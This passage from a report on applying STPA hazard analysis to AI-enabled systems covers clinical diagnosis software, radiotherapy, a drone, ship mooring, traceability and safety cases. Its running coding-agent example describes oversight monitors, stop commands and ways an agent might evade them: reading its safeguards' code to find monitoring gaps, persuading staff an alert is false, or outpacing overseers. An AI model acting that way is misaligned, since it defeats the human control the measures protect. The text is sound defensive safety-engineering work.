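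The problem with SC-5 is different: its wording is ambiguous. The researchers presumably want the clinician to understand what the software's output means, but requiring that the clinician's understanding "aligns" with the output could also be read as requiring agreement, in which case the clinician would share the software's mistake whenever it suggested the wrong diagnosis.

H-1 and H-2 describe how a person thinks, not a state of the whole system. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, over-reliance would appear in step four, as one cause of a hazard such as "the patient receives treatment for the wrong condition". Inverting that hazard would give a constraint that someone could check against patient records.

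### From unsafe actions to a screen

Hagiwara and colleagues examined five control actions, such as the software providing a diagnosis and the clinician verifying it. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The causes fell into four groups: limits of the algorithms, limited computing resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. The researchers concentrated on the interface and trust, and wrote six design guidelines, which they then built into a prototype screen:

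| Guideline | Unsafe control actions | Features of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Make explanations clear | UCA-7, 8, 9 | Structured panels, simpler images, summaries written by a language model |
| G2: Show the system's status and reliability | UCA-2, 3, 4 | Live status indicator, confidence score |
| G3: Let clinicians ask for more explanation | UCA-5, 6 | Buttons and prompts for further questions |
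| G4: Encourage the right amount of trust | UCA-10, 11, 12 | Prompts to reflect, reminders to verify |
| G5: Keep explanations consistent | UCA-8 | Score for agreement between explanation methods |
| G6: Limit mental workload | UCA-6, 10 | Uncluttered layout, patient details on the same screen |

UCA-1 does not appear beside any guideline.

SC-1 does not specify how much reliance is too much, and neither do the later steps in this chain. In UCA-10, the clinician does not "adequately" review the output, and in UCA-11, the clinician accepts it without checking the reasoning. These lead to G4, under which designers should encourage "appropriate reliance", and G4 leads to the prompts and reminders. A busy clinician could dismiss a reminder without checking anything.

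A testable version of SC-1 would compare clinicians' decisions with and without the software. For example, it might require that when the software is wrong, clinicians misdiagnose at most two percentage points more often than they do unaided. The same test could check a limit for SC-2, such as clinicians rejecting no more than 5% of correct suggestions. These constraints and numbers are illustrations, and a hospital would need clinical reasons for the limits it chose.

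### What the agreement score measures

Hagiwara and colleagues set numerical limits for the agreement score in G5. The idea is that clinicians should be more careful when two methods of explaining a model's decision disagree.

They tested this on 40 images of moles and melanomas, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Two of the explanation methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. To compare them, the researchers divided the area that both methods highlighted by the area that at least one of them highlighted:

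agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical highlights. The average was 0.13, so the two methods mostly highlighted different areas. Another pair of methods estimates how much certain concepts contributed to the diagnosis. These agreed better, averaging 0.70 on a different measure (cosine similarity), though some images scored below 0.50.

The researchers treat a score of 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low, and low agreement can trigger a warning or a prompt to reflect. With highlights, the average score was 0.13 and the reported variance was 0.01, so more than four in five test images must have scored below 0.4. In the researchers' example, the software confidently labels an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the clinician looks again because of a "relatively low" score of 0.363. But that score is nearly three times the average.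 A clinician who saw the warning on most images would probably stop paying attention to it, as with the false alarms in the coding agent example.

No clinicians took part in the test, so it measured only the explanations. It is relevant to SC-3, which is about consistency, but cannot show whether anyone relies too heavily on the software. The researchers also did not report whether the model was wrong more often when agreement was low. They acknowledge that the methods could agree on a wrong diagnosis or disagree about a correct one.

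They also point out that the screen could cause the problem it is meant to prevent, if clinicians read the short summary and skip the explanations behind it. They plan to study how clinicians use the prototype.

### Adaptive radiotherapy with Ethos

Hospitals that buy a finished system have fewer options than the people who design it. Two studies of radiotherapy show what they can do.

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff make a new treatment plan from a scan taken during the session, because the patient's organs may have moved since the original scan. Massachusetts General Hospital installed Varian's Ethos system for this treatment in 2022. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy et al., 2025) describes how a team there applied STPA before the first treatments and during the first year of use.

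They call the workflow highly automated but do not specify which steps use AI and which use conventional software. Other researchers describe the Ethos workflow as AI-driven. A trained model is most likely used for contouring, which means outlining the tumour and nearby organs on the day's scan. Passing data between systems and calculating the dose a second time are conventional automation.

The team listed 119 control actions and found 496 unsafe ones. They then asked whether the hospital's existing checks would catch each unsafe action:

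| Would existing checks catch it? | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Yes | 257 |
| Possibly | 144 |
| Unlikely | 95 |

They looked for new mitigations only for the 239 actions in the last two rows. This kept the work manageable, but it left the other 257 dependent on existing checks, which analysts applying STPA strictly would assume can fail.

Most contouring mistakes fell into the "possibly" group because a radiation oncologist reviews the outlines before the system generates the new plan. If a trained model draws part of the outline, that review is the main protection against its errors.

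Most of the unsafe actions came from how people used the system, and few came from system failures. The most common causes were forgetting or being distracted (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). The team proposed 277 mitigations, of which 28.9% required trained staff and 19.9% added a review by a physicist or another colleague. Automation was the least common type.

The hospital put several of these into practice. It set up a credentialing programme for everyone involved in adaptive treatment, and only physicists with that training may check adaptive plans. Before each treatment, a physicist leads a short team meeting. Afterwards, the physicist writes a note for the next team, and another physicist reviews the session.

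Foote and colleagues could not measure whether these steps reduced errors, because the hospital was changing its workflow throughout the study. They write that unsafe actions still occur but have less impact because staff are more alert to them. By the time they published, the hospital had delivered more than 600 adaptive treatment sessions.

Extra checks also take time. Delay or stress on the workflow made up 61.3% of the hazards that the team linked to unsafe actions. If there is a delay during a session, the patient's organs may move until the new plan no longer fits, so a check that prevents one mistake could contribute to another.

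Ethos does not automatically receive information about how to position the patient from MOSAIQ, the hospital's records system, which a different company makes. A therapist may forget to enter it or not know where it goes. Training helps therapists learn where to enter it, but does much less to prevent forgetting. An automatic transfer could help with both problems, but the hospital would probably need the cooperation of both vendors to set it up.

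### Tracking a moving tumour

The other radiotherapy study covers Radixact, an Accuray machine that delivers radiation in a spiral around the patient. Its Synchrony system tracks the tumour during treatment by taking X-ray images, typically every three to six seconds, and by monitoring the body's surface if breathing moves the tumour. It then shifts the metal parts that shape the beam so that the beam follows the tumour.

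*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) is best read as evidence about automation, because it does not describe any of these functions as AI. The study treated the vendor's algorithms as black boxes and concentrated on what the hospital department could control. A hospital would face much the same difficulty with an AI model inside a purchased machine.

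Specialists in STPA worked with staff at a large public hospital. From 21 control actions they derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios. The hospital staff then rated how "interesting" each scenario was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to Synchrony, or if it was hard to mitigate. They chose 61 for further work. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for an analysis of this size.

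In UCA-58, a therapist loads a treatment plan without entering the patient's tracking settings. Hindmarsh and colleagues list nine possible causes, including the four below. The hospital's mitigations for the first two come from the paper, and the rest of the last column is illustrative:

| Loss scenario | Who can remove the cause? | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist believes the default settings are suitable | Hospital | Test how the settings affect tracking, then provide training and a quick reference guide |
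| Someone recorded the patient's settings in the wrong place | Hospital | Choose one place for them, ideally in the digital patient record |
| The settings revert to the defaults before treatment | Vendor | Have a therapist read the settings on the screen before starting |
| The machine accepts the settings but does not apply them | Vendor | Test the machine on a moving dummy |

The hospital can detect the last two problems, but it can't fix the software that causes them. Accuray's manual lists the effect of the settings as a remaining risk, so in practice the hospital has to manage it.

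The study ended with eight planned actions, most of them about documents, guidance and tests of the tracking settings. One is to ask the vendor for more data about each treatment so that staff can assess how well the tracking worked. Hindmarsh and colleagues do not report results from any of the eight.

Controller constraints do not appear in the main text of either radiotherapy paper. In both, the mitigations come directly from unsafe actions and their causes. Inverting UCA-58 would give a constraint such as "the therapist must enter the patient's tracking settings when loading an adaptive plan". With the constraint written out, it is easier to see that a reference guide makes the right action more likely but does not ensure it. The vendor could ensure it by preventing the machine from starting until someone has confirmed the settings.

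### A drone that keeps its distance

Engineers who train their own model can change more than procedures. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports that the US Air Force spent one to two weeks applying STPA before flight-testing aircraft flown by AI. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest.

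Senczyszyn and colleagues study a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that turns readings from a laser scanner and other sensors directly into flight commands. Because there is no separate perception software to analyse, they divide the flight into three parts (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and test the network on one part at a time.

Their SC-1 has the measurable limit that the diagnosis study lacks: the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They identified four unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance, such as turning away too late or too weakly. They then flew the drone past a single tree in different winds:

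| Wind | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded.

All 20 flights past the single tree in still air succeeded, yet the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree. A success rate therefore cannot show whether the drone satisfies SC-1. The sample is also too small to measure success precisely. By the formula for clean tests, 20 successes in 20 flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

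Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. This conclusion does not follow from their own constraint, which the drone broke even without wind. They treat the close passes as harmless because the drone didn't crash, but each one is still a hazard in STPA. If the 0.25-metre minimum is stricter than necessary, they would need to justify a smaller distance.

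Besides the wind limit, they propose two changes to training. One adds practice at each wind level, for three million time steps per level. The other penalises the drone for flying too close. To score flights, they had already used a penalty that grows as the distance *d* shrinks:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − *d*) / 0.25

The penalty is −2.5 at half the permitted distance and −5 at contact. A penalty like this in training discourages close passes but doesn't rule them out, because the network may still learn to pass close if the reward for a shorter route is larger than the penalty. Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of retraining to future work.

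They also include a constraint, SC-2, which requires the system to detect when the drone gets too close anyway and prevent a collision, but they describe no specific mitigation for it. One possibility is a separate program that reads the laser scanner and takes over if an obstacle is too near. The program would need some protection against scanner faults, since the network relies on the same readings.

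### How precise can a limit on perception be?

Published constraints on perception in cars range from very vague to very exact. One constraint in Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) requires that the reliability and latency of a driverless fleet's perception, wireless links and other functions "all be acceptable". This is too vague for an engineer to use to design or test a camera system.

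In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show what the missing detail might look like. They do not present their work as STPA, but they also start from a hazard to the whole vehicle, namely leaving its lane or colliding. They assume a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side when the car is centred.

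They derive a limit for the perception system, whose estimate of the car's position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row. From this and related limits they derive targets for the model that detects lane markings. It must find more than 91% of the markings, and more than 99.5% of those it reports must be real.

The numbers still depend on judgement. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that the model would need an accuracy of at least 97.3% if errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. They settled on 88.9%, partly because they expect other parts of the system to compensate. If those parts work less well than expected, 88.9% may not be enough.

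### Mooring a ship

The simplest example of deriving a mitigation from a constraint comes from shipping. *Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Mooring System Using STPA* (Sumon, 2026) analyses robotic arms that tie a ship to bollards, the posts on a quay. *Demonstrating a Model-Based Systems Engineering Approach* (2026) describes the same kind of system, which finds the bollards by camera, but does not state whether a trained model interprets the images.

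Sumon found 16 unsafe control actions and 64 loss scenarios. One action and its constraint lead directly to a requirement:

- **UCA-12:** The system fastens the mooring lines before it has detected the right bollard.
- **Constraint:** The system must not fasten the lines before detecting the right bollard.
- **Requirement:** The system must validate the bollard detection before it enables the "fasten mooring lines" action.

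This is an automatic check, like the one on the calendar agent's tool calls. How much protection it gives depends on what "validate" means. If the software only confirms that the camera has reported a bollard, the arms could still fasten a line to something the camera has mistaken for one. Checking the detection against a map of the quay or a second sensor would catch more of these mistakes. Sumon's slides list test cases as planned evidence but give no results.

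### Finding risks in written reports

STPA has also produced mitigations for AI that handles text. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a system at The Aerospace Corporation, which works on US space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports on their customers. One language model picks out passages with negative sentiment, and another looks for similar problems affecting several customers. People then review the results.

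Crombie and Byrne proposed more than 100 mitigations. They give 155 loss scenarios in total, although the categories they list add up to 169. These examples show how they connected hazards with ways of enforcing constraints:

| Hazard | Constraint | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Managers leave negative items out of their reports | Guidance emphasises reporting them | The chief engineer's office |
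| The system raises too many false alarms | Tuning requirements limit the false positive rate | Criteria the model must meet before tuning ends |
| The system misses too many risks | Tuning requirements cover the true negative rate | Tests with feedback from users |

Improving the models would not reduce the hazard in the first row, because they can't detect a risk that nobody wrote down. The constraint in that row already prescribes a mitigation, which is guidance. Replacing it with a condition such as "reports must include every known problem that meets a stated threshold" would let the company consider alternatives, for example a compulsory question in the report form.

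The last row contains a mistake. The true negative rate is the share of harmless items the model correctly ignores, so a requirement on it limits false alarms. A model that never flagged anything would have a true negative rate of 100% and miss every risk. To limit missed risks, the company needs a requirement on the true positive rate, the share of real risks the model finds. Crombie and Byrne use that measure for a similar hazard, in which the system overlooks an important risk.

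### Redesign, automatic checks, procedures and training

The mitigations in these studies depend heavily on who did the analysis:

| System | Who did the analysis | Main mitigations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis software | Researchers designing an interface | Redesign of the screen, with prompts and scores | Prototype, not tested with clinicians |
| Ethos | Hospital staff | Training and procedures | Several in use, effect not measured |
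| Radixact Synchrony | STPA specialists and hospital staff | Procedures, guidance and training | Planned |
| Drone | Researchers training the model | Retraining and a wind limit | Retraining results not reported |
| Mooring system | A researcher working on ship approval | Automatic check | Proposed |
| Risk reports | The organisation using the models | Model tuning, monitoring, reviews and guidance | Proposed |

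Redesign can remove a cause, such as a confusing screen, or make a dangerous action impossible. It usually requires access to the product, which the hospitals did not have. Retraining is a weaker form of redesign because developers still have to test whether the model's behaviour has changed enough.

An automatic check doesn't rely on anyone remembering it, but it needs a condition that software can evaluate. Software can evaluate whether the settings have been confirmed, but not whether a clinician relies too heavily on the AI. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes an STPA-derived safety supervisor that Amazon Robotics is still developing.

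Hospitals can sometimes add such checks without waiting for a vendor. Foote and colleagues cite Rippke and colleagues' study of an MRI-guided adaptive system, in which an automated tool found errors in contours and plans that people might otherwise have missed.

Procedures and training are the easiest mitigations for a hospital to introduce, and they can deal with situations that designers did not foresee. But they rely on the same people whose mistakes they are meant to prevent. In the Ethos analysis, forgetting and rushing together accounted for 37.3% of the causes, more than twice the share for poor training. A trained physicist can still forget a step, and a rushed team may shorten a meeting.

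A hospital has more influence over a machine's design before buying it. At that stage, it could write constraints into the purchase requirements, such as "the machine must not start an adaptive treatment until someone has confirmed this patient's tracking settings". The vendor could decide how to satisfy the constraint, and the hospital could test the solution before treating its first patient.

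## How are constraints recorded and traced to the mitigations they justify?

Mitigations often stay in place after people have forgotten what they are for. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff at an AI company might gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Some of those rules may be useless, but others may guard against rare but serious problems. To tell them apart, staff need a record of the constraint each rule is meant to satisfy.

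In STPA, analysts use trace links to record which constraints justify each mitigation. A trace link is a reference from one item in the analysis to the item that justifies it.

### The chain from a mitigation to a loss

Leveson and Thomas write these references in square brackets at the end of each item. The following items come from their brake unit example:

| Item | Content | Reference in brackets |
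|---|---|---|
| H-4 | On the ground, the aircraft gets too near something it could hit | L-1, L-2, L-5 |
| H-4.3 | The aircraft slows down after V1 during take-off | None, but the number shows that it belongs to H-4 |
| UCA-2 | The brake unit brakes during a normal take-off | H-4.3 |
| C-2 | The brake unit must not brake during a normal take-off | UCA-2 |

To see why C-2 exists, a reader can follow the references up from it to the loss L-1 (injury or death). Each loss scenario refers to the unsafe action it explains, or directly to a hazard if the controller gave the right command but nothing carried it out.

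Because every item leads back to a loss, a team can rank its results by how serious the losses are. The team can also use the links to find gaps. Leveson and Thomas suggest that a hazard may be missing if an unsafe control action does not lead to any listed hazard.

Their diagram of links covers the results of the four steps. They list mitigations and test cases among the ways to use those results, so analysts have to add the last links themselves. For the coding agent's live alerts, the chain is:

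M-1 (live alerts) → CSC-1 (alert within F minutes) → LS-1 (delayed feedback) → UCA-4.3a (late stop command) → H-6 (the agent outpaces its overseers) → L-1 and L-6 (loss of proprietary information, loss of control)

The losses, H-6, UCA-4.3a and the delayed feedback scenario come from Carlucci and colleagues. The rest, including the link from UCA-4.3a to H-6, is an illustration.

### One item, several links

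Most items belong to more than one chain. In Carlucci and colleagues' paper, hazard H-6 leads to five of the six losses. The slow internal procedure (LS-2) is the source of both CSC-2 and CSC-3, and mitigation M-3 serves both CSC-3 and SC-6b.

Links that are too broad can make a mitigation look more useful than it is. Carlucci and colleagues connect their delayed feedback scenario to four unsafe actions: the oversight team gives a stop command late, the engineer fails to kill an unresponsive agent, the engineer kills it too late, and the agent starts writing code before it has the full task. M-1 sends alerts to the oversight team, so it helps only with the first. If the record linked M-1 only to "delayed feedback", a reader could conclude that it dealt with all four.

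### What to record

A bare link from CC-1 to UCA-4.3a would explain why the team needs a deadline, but not why the deadline is ten minutes or who has to keep it. A fuller record for CC-1 might look like this, with invented entries for everything except the source items and the stopping time:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CC-1 |
| Wording | The oversight team must issue the stop command within 10 minutes of a session first meeting a defined stop criterion |
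| Source | UCA-4.3a, which can lead to H-6 |
| Rationale | A later command may arrive after the harm |
| Assumptions | A-1: After meeting a criterion, the agent needs at least 11 minutes to cause harm |
| | A-2: A session stops within 35 seconds of the command |
| | A-3: The company also satisfies SC-8a, so it can safely stop a session at any point |
| Owner | Head of the oversight team |
| Mitigations | M-1 and M-2 |
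| Evidence | Timed drill, from criterion to stop command: not yet held |
| Status | Unknown |

A-1 and A-2 are the reason for the ten minutes. Even if the team gives the command at the last moment, the session ends before the agent can cause the harm.

A constraint's owner is the person who has to act if the constraint no longer holds. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents often don't name one. The documents describe four mechanisms that restrict a coding agent (access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code and sandboxes) but don't identify who writes the policy behind each. Reviewers check individual code changes, so without a policy owner, nobody may notice that many small exceptions have added up to a large one.

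The status field can use the same paper's three verdicts: evidenced, violated and unknown. Carlucci and colleagues used them to judge companies' published safety arrangements from outside. With "unknown" as a separate verdict, a company can't count a constraint as satisfied merely because nobody has seen it broken.

The mitigations need records too. These entries are also illustrations, using the earlier targets of two minutes for an alert and five for a decision:

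| Mitigation | Constraint | Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-1: Live alerts | CSC-1 | A-4: The monitor recognises every stop criterion | Monitoring team | 60 planted sessions, all with alerts within 2 minutes | Evidenced |
| M-2: The person on duty can stop a session without approval | CSC-2 | A-5: Alerts rarely overlap | Head of the oversight team | Unannounced drills: not yet held | Unknown |
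| M-3: Software pauses the session if nobody answers within 5 minutes | CSC-3, SC-6b | A-6: A pause also halts any programs the agent has started | Infrastructure team | None planned | Unknown |

### Checking the record in both directions

The first check goes through the constraints to see whether each has a mitigation and evidence. CSC-1 has both. CC-1 and CSC-2 have mitigations, but their drills have not taken place. CSC-3 and SC-6b rely on M-3, which nobody plans to test. SC-8a appears only inside assumption A-3, and no mitigation in the record satisfies it, so the company does not yet know that it can stop a session safely.

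In the second check, the team starts from the mitigations and looks for the constraint that justifies each one. M-1, M-2 and M-3 all pass. If the company also required staff to give a reason when they close an alert without a full review, that rule would fail, because the record has no constraint for it. The team could add one, such as "a session that has met a stop criterion must not continue because someone closed its alert unread". Asking for a reason would satisfy this constraint only in part, since someone can type a reason without reading anything. If the team can't find a constraint that the rule serves, it can consider dropping the rule.

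Both checks cover only what is already in the record. Carlucci and colleagues connect four scenarios to UCA-4.3a, and the record deals with two. In one of the other two, the warning sign is buried in routine data. In the other, automated systems pick up the harmful output before the stop command arrives. Neither has a constraint in the record, so the checks would miss the gap. To find it, the team would have to check the list of scenarios for any without a constraint.

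### Links that exist and are wrong

A traceability link can be present but misleading, as an example in the handbook shows. The table of unsafe actions links UCA-2 to H-4.3 and H-4.6. H-4.6 is too little acceleration during take-off, which braking could cause. The text just below the table links UCA-2 to H-4.3 and H-4.5 instead, and describes H-4.5 as too little acceleration. But in the list of hazards, H-4.5 is uneven acceleration that turns the aircraft towards other objects. Someone may have renumbered the list without updating this reference.

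A second error has larger consequences. UCA-1 is the brake unit failing to brake on landing, and UCA-2 is the unit braking during take-off, but the examples of loss scenarios label the failure to brake on landing UCA-2. A reader who follows that label from the wet runway scenario arrives at C-2, which prohibits braking, instead of C-1, which requires it.

Another reference links the flight crew switching off the brake unit to H-7, which the chapter lists as a drone failing to complete a surveillance mission.

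These mistakes do little harm in a teaching text because readers can see what the examples mean. In a project with thousands of links, they might lead someone to design a test from the wrong constraint.

Carlucci and colleagues' paper shows the effect of a missing link. Only two of its 22 unsafe actions refer to H-6, and both are the agent's: writing code after being told to stop, and running commands beyond its task. An engineer who searched the table for causes of H-6 would find nothing about the oversight team, although a late stop command is an obvious cause.

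Software can find some of these errors, but others require someone who understands the items:

| Error | Who can find it? |
|---|---|
| A reference to an item that doesn't exist | Software |
| One label for two different items | Software, if both items are in the same database |
| Two versions of the same item with different links | Software, if it can tell that they are the same item |
| A constraint without a mitigation or evidence | Software |
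| A reference to a real but wrong item, such as H-7 | A reader |
| A missing link where other links exist, as with UCA-4.3a and H-6 | A reader |
| A mitigation that does not satisfy its constraint | A reader, with the help of tests |

Storing each item once and having every table refer to that record would prevent the third kind of error but not the fifth, because every table would repeat the same wrong link.

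### Standards and tools

Companies can use SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) to show that they have complied with a contract or regulation. According to Vernacchia, the standard divides each of STPA's four steps into sub-steps, each with objectives, activities and results to document. A companion document, J3187, gives advice on how to do the work. An auditor can use these requirements to find a missing table, but a complete set of tables could still contain errors like those in the handbook.

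A company using the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework would test CC-1 and CSC-1 to CSC-3, then argue that together they achieve the goal in SC-6a. It would not test SC-6a directly, because only controller and scenario constraints are expected to be verifiable under the framework.

Eclipse also recommends grouping constraints under a parent when one unsafe action needs several, for example CFC-3.1 and CFC-3.2 under CFC-3. It recommends writing each constraint as a statement of fact, without "must" or "shall". CC-1 would become "the oversight team issues the stop command within 10 minutes", which a test can show to be true or false.

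Software suppliers have difficulty tracing constraints to losses because software usually causes harm only as part of a larger system. A company that supplies a monitoring program may be able to trace its constraints to a hazard such as "the alert arrives late", while the customer knows which losses could follow. The two companies can trace the constraints to those losses only if they connect their records.

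Engineers who already model their system's design can store the analysis beside that model. *stpa capella* is an experimental add-on for Capella, a tool for modelling system architecture. Analysts can use the add-on alone or connect it to the architecture model. If it is connected, an engineer who changes a component can look up the control loops it belongs to and the hazards those loops prevent.

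*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the analysis into the program code. Each loss, hazard or unsafe action is a Python object that includes its links. Developers can attach these objects to the components they build. In one example, the program stops with an error if a component has no responsibility from the analysis.

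The framework also uses a language model to draft parts of the analysis and suggest links. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the control structure from the brake example and asked for 50 unsafe actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers rated 78% of the unsafe actions and 98% of the scenarios as correct and useful.

Those ratings are weak evidence of whether the links were right. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 led to hazards outside the brake example, such as a satellite failing to collect data, and the reviewers accepted all 22. One of the five unsafe actions printed in the paper links the brake unit's failure to engage automatic braking to H-1, aircraft coming too close to each other in flight.

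In a separate, direct test of links, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had the model classify 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook's appendix as linked or not, then compared its answers with the handbook's. The model identified every link in the handbook and suggested nine more (calculated from the reported percentages). At least one of the nine looks like a real omission from the handbook, the link between unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient and physical injury to a patient or non-patient.

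But a model can find every correct link by linking almost everything. In the military aviation example, the percentages imply that the model linked all 21 pairs. A reader could still use such a model to list possible omissions, as long as the reader decides which to accept. The next section discusses how far to trust analyses made with language models.

If the system under analysis is a coding agent, keeping the analysis in the code could let the agent read it and learn which behaviour the monitor misses. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, staff keep gaps in the monitoring secret from the agent, although it can read the documentation and code of its safeguards. One of their constraints, SC-7a, also requires the company to maintain safety criteria and monitoring tools independently of the AI they evaluate. Letting the agent edit the record or write the tests for M-1 would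 violate this constraint. The company would therefore need to store the analysis where the agent cannot access it.

### From a constraint to a test

A link from M-1 to CSC-1 shows what the alerts are for. The company needs separate evidence that they work, and the wording of the constraint supplies the pass mark:

| Constraint | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-1 | Plant sessions that meet each stop criterion | Every alert arrives within 2 minutes |
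| CSC-2 | Send realistic alerts without warning the person on duty | Every decision comes within 5 minutes |
| CSC-3 | Leave an alert unanswered | The session pauses after 5 minutes |
| CC-1 | Run the whole sequence, from criterion to stop command | The command comes within 10 minutes |

The last test is necessary even if the first three succeed, because the alert might arrive on time but omit the session's identifier, which could lead the person on duty to stop the wrong session.

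A passed test also leaves some uncertainty. In the record, all 60 planted sessions produced an alert on time, but by the formula for clean tests, the monitor could still be late or silent in up to about 5% of such sessions. That figure applies only to sessions like the planted ones, so it does not cover sessions that meet a criterion in ways the testers did not think of.

Eclipse also recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately break part of the system to see how the rest responds. If they block an alert on its way to the team, M-3 should pause the session after five minutes. But if they switch off the monitor, there is no alert, so the person on duty has nothing to decide and M-3 never starts its timer. All three mitigations fail together, although each has its own constraint in the record.

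The team can record this dependence as a link from M-2 and M-3 to M-1. It can also write a new scenario constraint, "a session must not run unless the monitor is checking it". The software could satisfy that constraint by pausing every session when the monitor stops responding.

### From links to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. The links in an STPA analysis already follow this structure, so a program can use them to produce a first draft of the safety case.

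Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, built such a program and tried it on a simplified collision avoidance system for aircraft. It creates claims at six levels. The right-hand column applies them to the coding agent as an illustration:

| Level | What the claim covers | Claim for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
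| 1 | Losses | The company does not lose secrets or control of its codebase through the agent |
| 2 | Hazards | The agent does not outpace its overseers |
| 3 | Control actions | The team's use of the stop command is safe |
| 4 | Unsafe control actions | The stop command does not come too late |
| 5 | Loss scenarios | Delayed feedback does not hold up the stop command |
| 6 | Mitigations | The live alerts are in place and verified |

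The program works down each branch in turn. If one mitigation deals with several scenarios, the program creates the claim once and links it to each scenario.

The draft also includes assumptions at every level. For example, the argument that the stop command never comes too late assumes that the analysts have found all the reasons why it might be late. Each assumption has a matching activity, such as a review by colleagues. The software records separately whether people think the activity would be adequate and whether anyone has carried it out. In the aircraft example, the team had accepted the plans for 12 assumptions but carried out only eight of the activities. The software marked the other four as errors.

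These checks have the same limits as the checks on CC-1. The software warns if an unsafe action has no scenarios, because that is probably a mistake, but it would not warn that the record for the late stop command covers only two of the four.

The six levels also leave out controller and scenario constraints and go straight from a scenario to its mitigation. The statement "The live alerts are in place and verified" does not specify how fast an alert must be. Adding CSC-1 between levels 5 and 6 would provide the two-minute limit that the test has to check.

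Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automatically generating a safety case does not make its argument correct or sufficient, and may give people false confidence. A wrong link in the analysis would become a wrong step in the argument, even though the document would look finished.

Analysts can also use STPA to look for gaps in an existing safety case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the scenario in a published safety case sketch, where an AI company uses an agent that may not be trustworthy for research on sensitive code. The aim is to find ways the agent could leak the code, so that a company can check whether its argument covers them.

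### Replacing the agent with a stronger model

Suppose the company replaces its coding agent with a stronger model. The hazards stay the same, and so does most of the wording of CC-1. What changes is the support for them. By following the links from the agent, the team can list what it has to reopen:

| Item | Why the new model affects it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A-1: At least 11 minutes before harm | The new model may work faster | Measure the time again |
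| A-4 and the test of M-1 | The new model may meet a criterion in ways the monitor does not recognise | Repeat the test with sessions by the new model |
| A-5 and the drills for M-2 | More activity may mean more alerts at once | Count the alerts in a trial, then hold the drills |
| A-6 and M-3 | The new model may start more programs in the background | Test whether a pause halts them all |

M-2 itself, the authority to stop a session without approval, needs no change.

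Suppose the new measurement for A-1 is seven minutes. With two minutes for the alert, five for the decision and 35 seconds for the stop, the session would end after 7 minutes and 35 seconds, which is too late. If the company shortens the decision to four minutes, the total falls to 6 minutes and 35 seconds:

120 + 240 + 35 = 395 seconds, which is less than 420

The deadline in CC-1 would then fall from ten minutes to six. CSC-2, CSC-3, the timer in M-3 and the pass marks of three tests would change with it. The company would also have to find out whether people can make a sound decision in four minutes. If they can't, it would need a faster alert or a mitigation that does not depend on a quick decision.

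The team should finish this work before the switch, because monitoring set up for the old model may not suit the new one. To enforce this, the company could record the model version with each piece of evidence. Changing the version would then reset that evidence's status to "unknown", and the company could refuse to deploy the new model while any essential item had that status.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe two software functions that could help with such changes. One would detect when a design change affects the safety analysis, and the other would mark the parts of the safety case that need updating. They demonstrated the first in earlier work and leave automatic updates across the whole chain to future work.

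Links lead only to items already in the record. A stronger model may also do things the old one could not, such as persuading the person on duty that an alert is false, and that scenario won't be in the record until someone thinks of it. The team therefore has to repeat steps three and four for the model's new abilities, as well as reopen the old entries.

### Noticing changes that nobody planned

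Assumptions can also stop being true while the model stays the same. Suppose engineers give the agent standing access to a live system because repeated permission requests slow them down. The agent no longer needs to obtain a password before it can cause harm, so the 11 minutes in A-1 may shrink to one. Nothing prompts the team to look at CC-1, because no one has replaced the model.

To get a warning, the company can attach a measurement to each assumption and set a level at which someone has to reopen the linked items. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several suitable measurements, including the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions and the amount of code it produces compared with what reviewers can handle. For the running example, the company might use the following, with invented warning levels:

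| Assumption | Measurement | Warning level | Items to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
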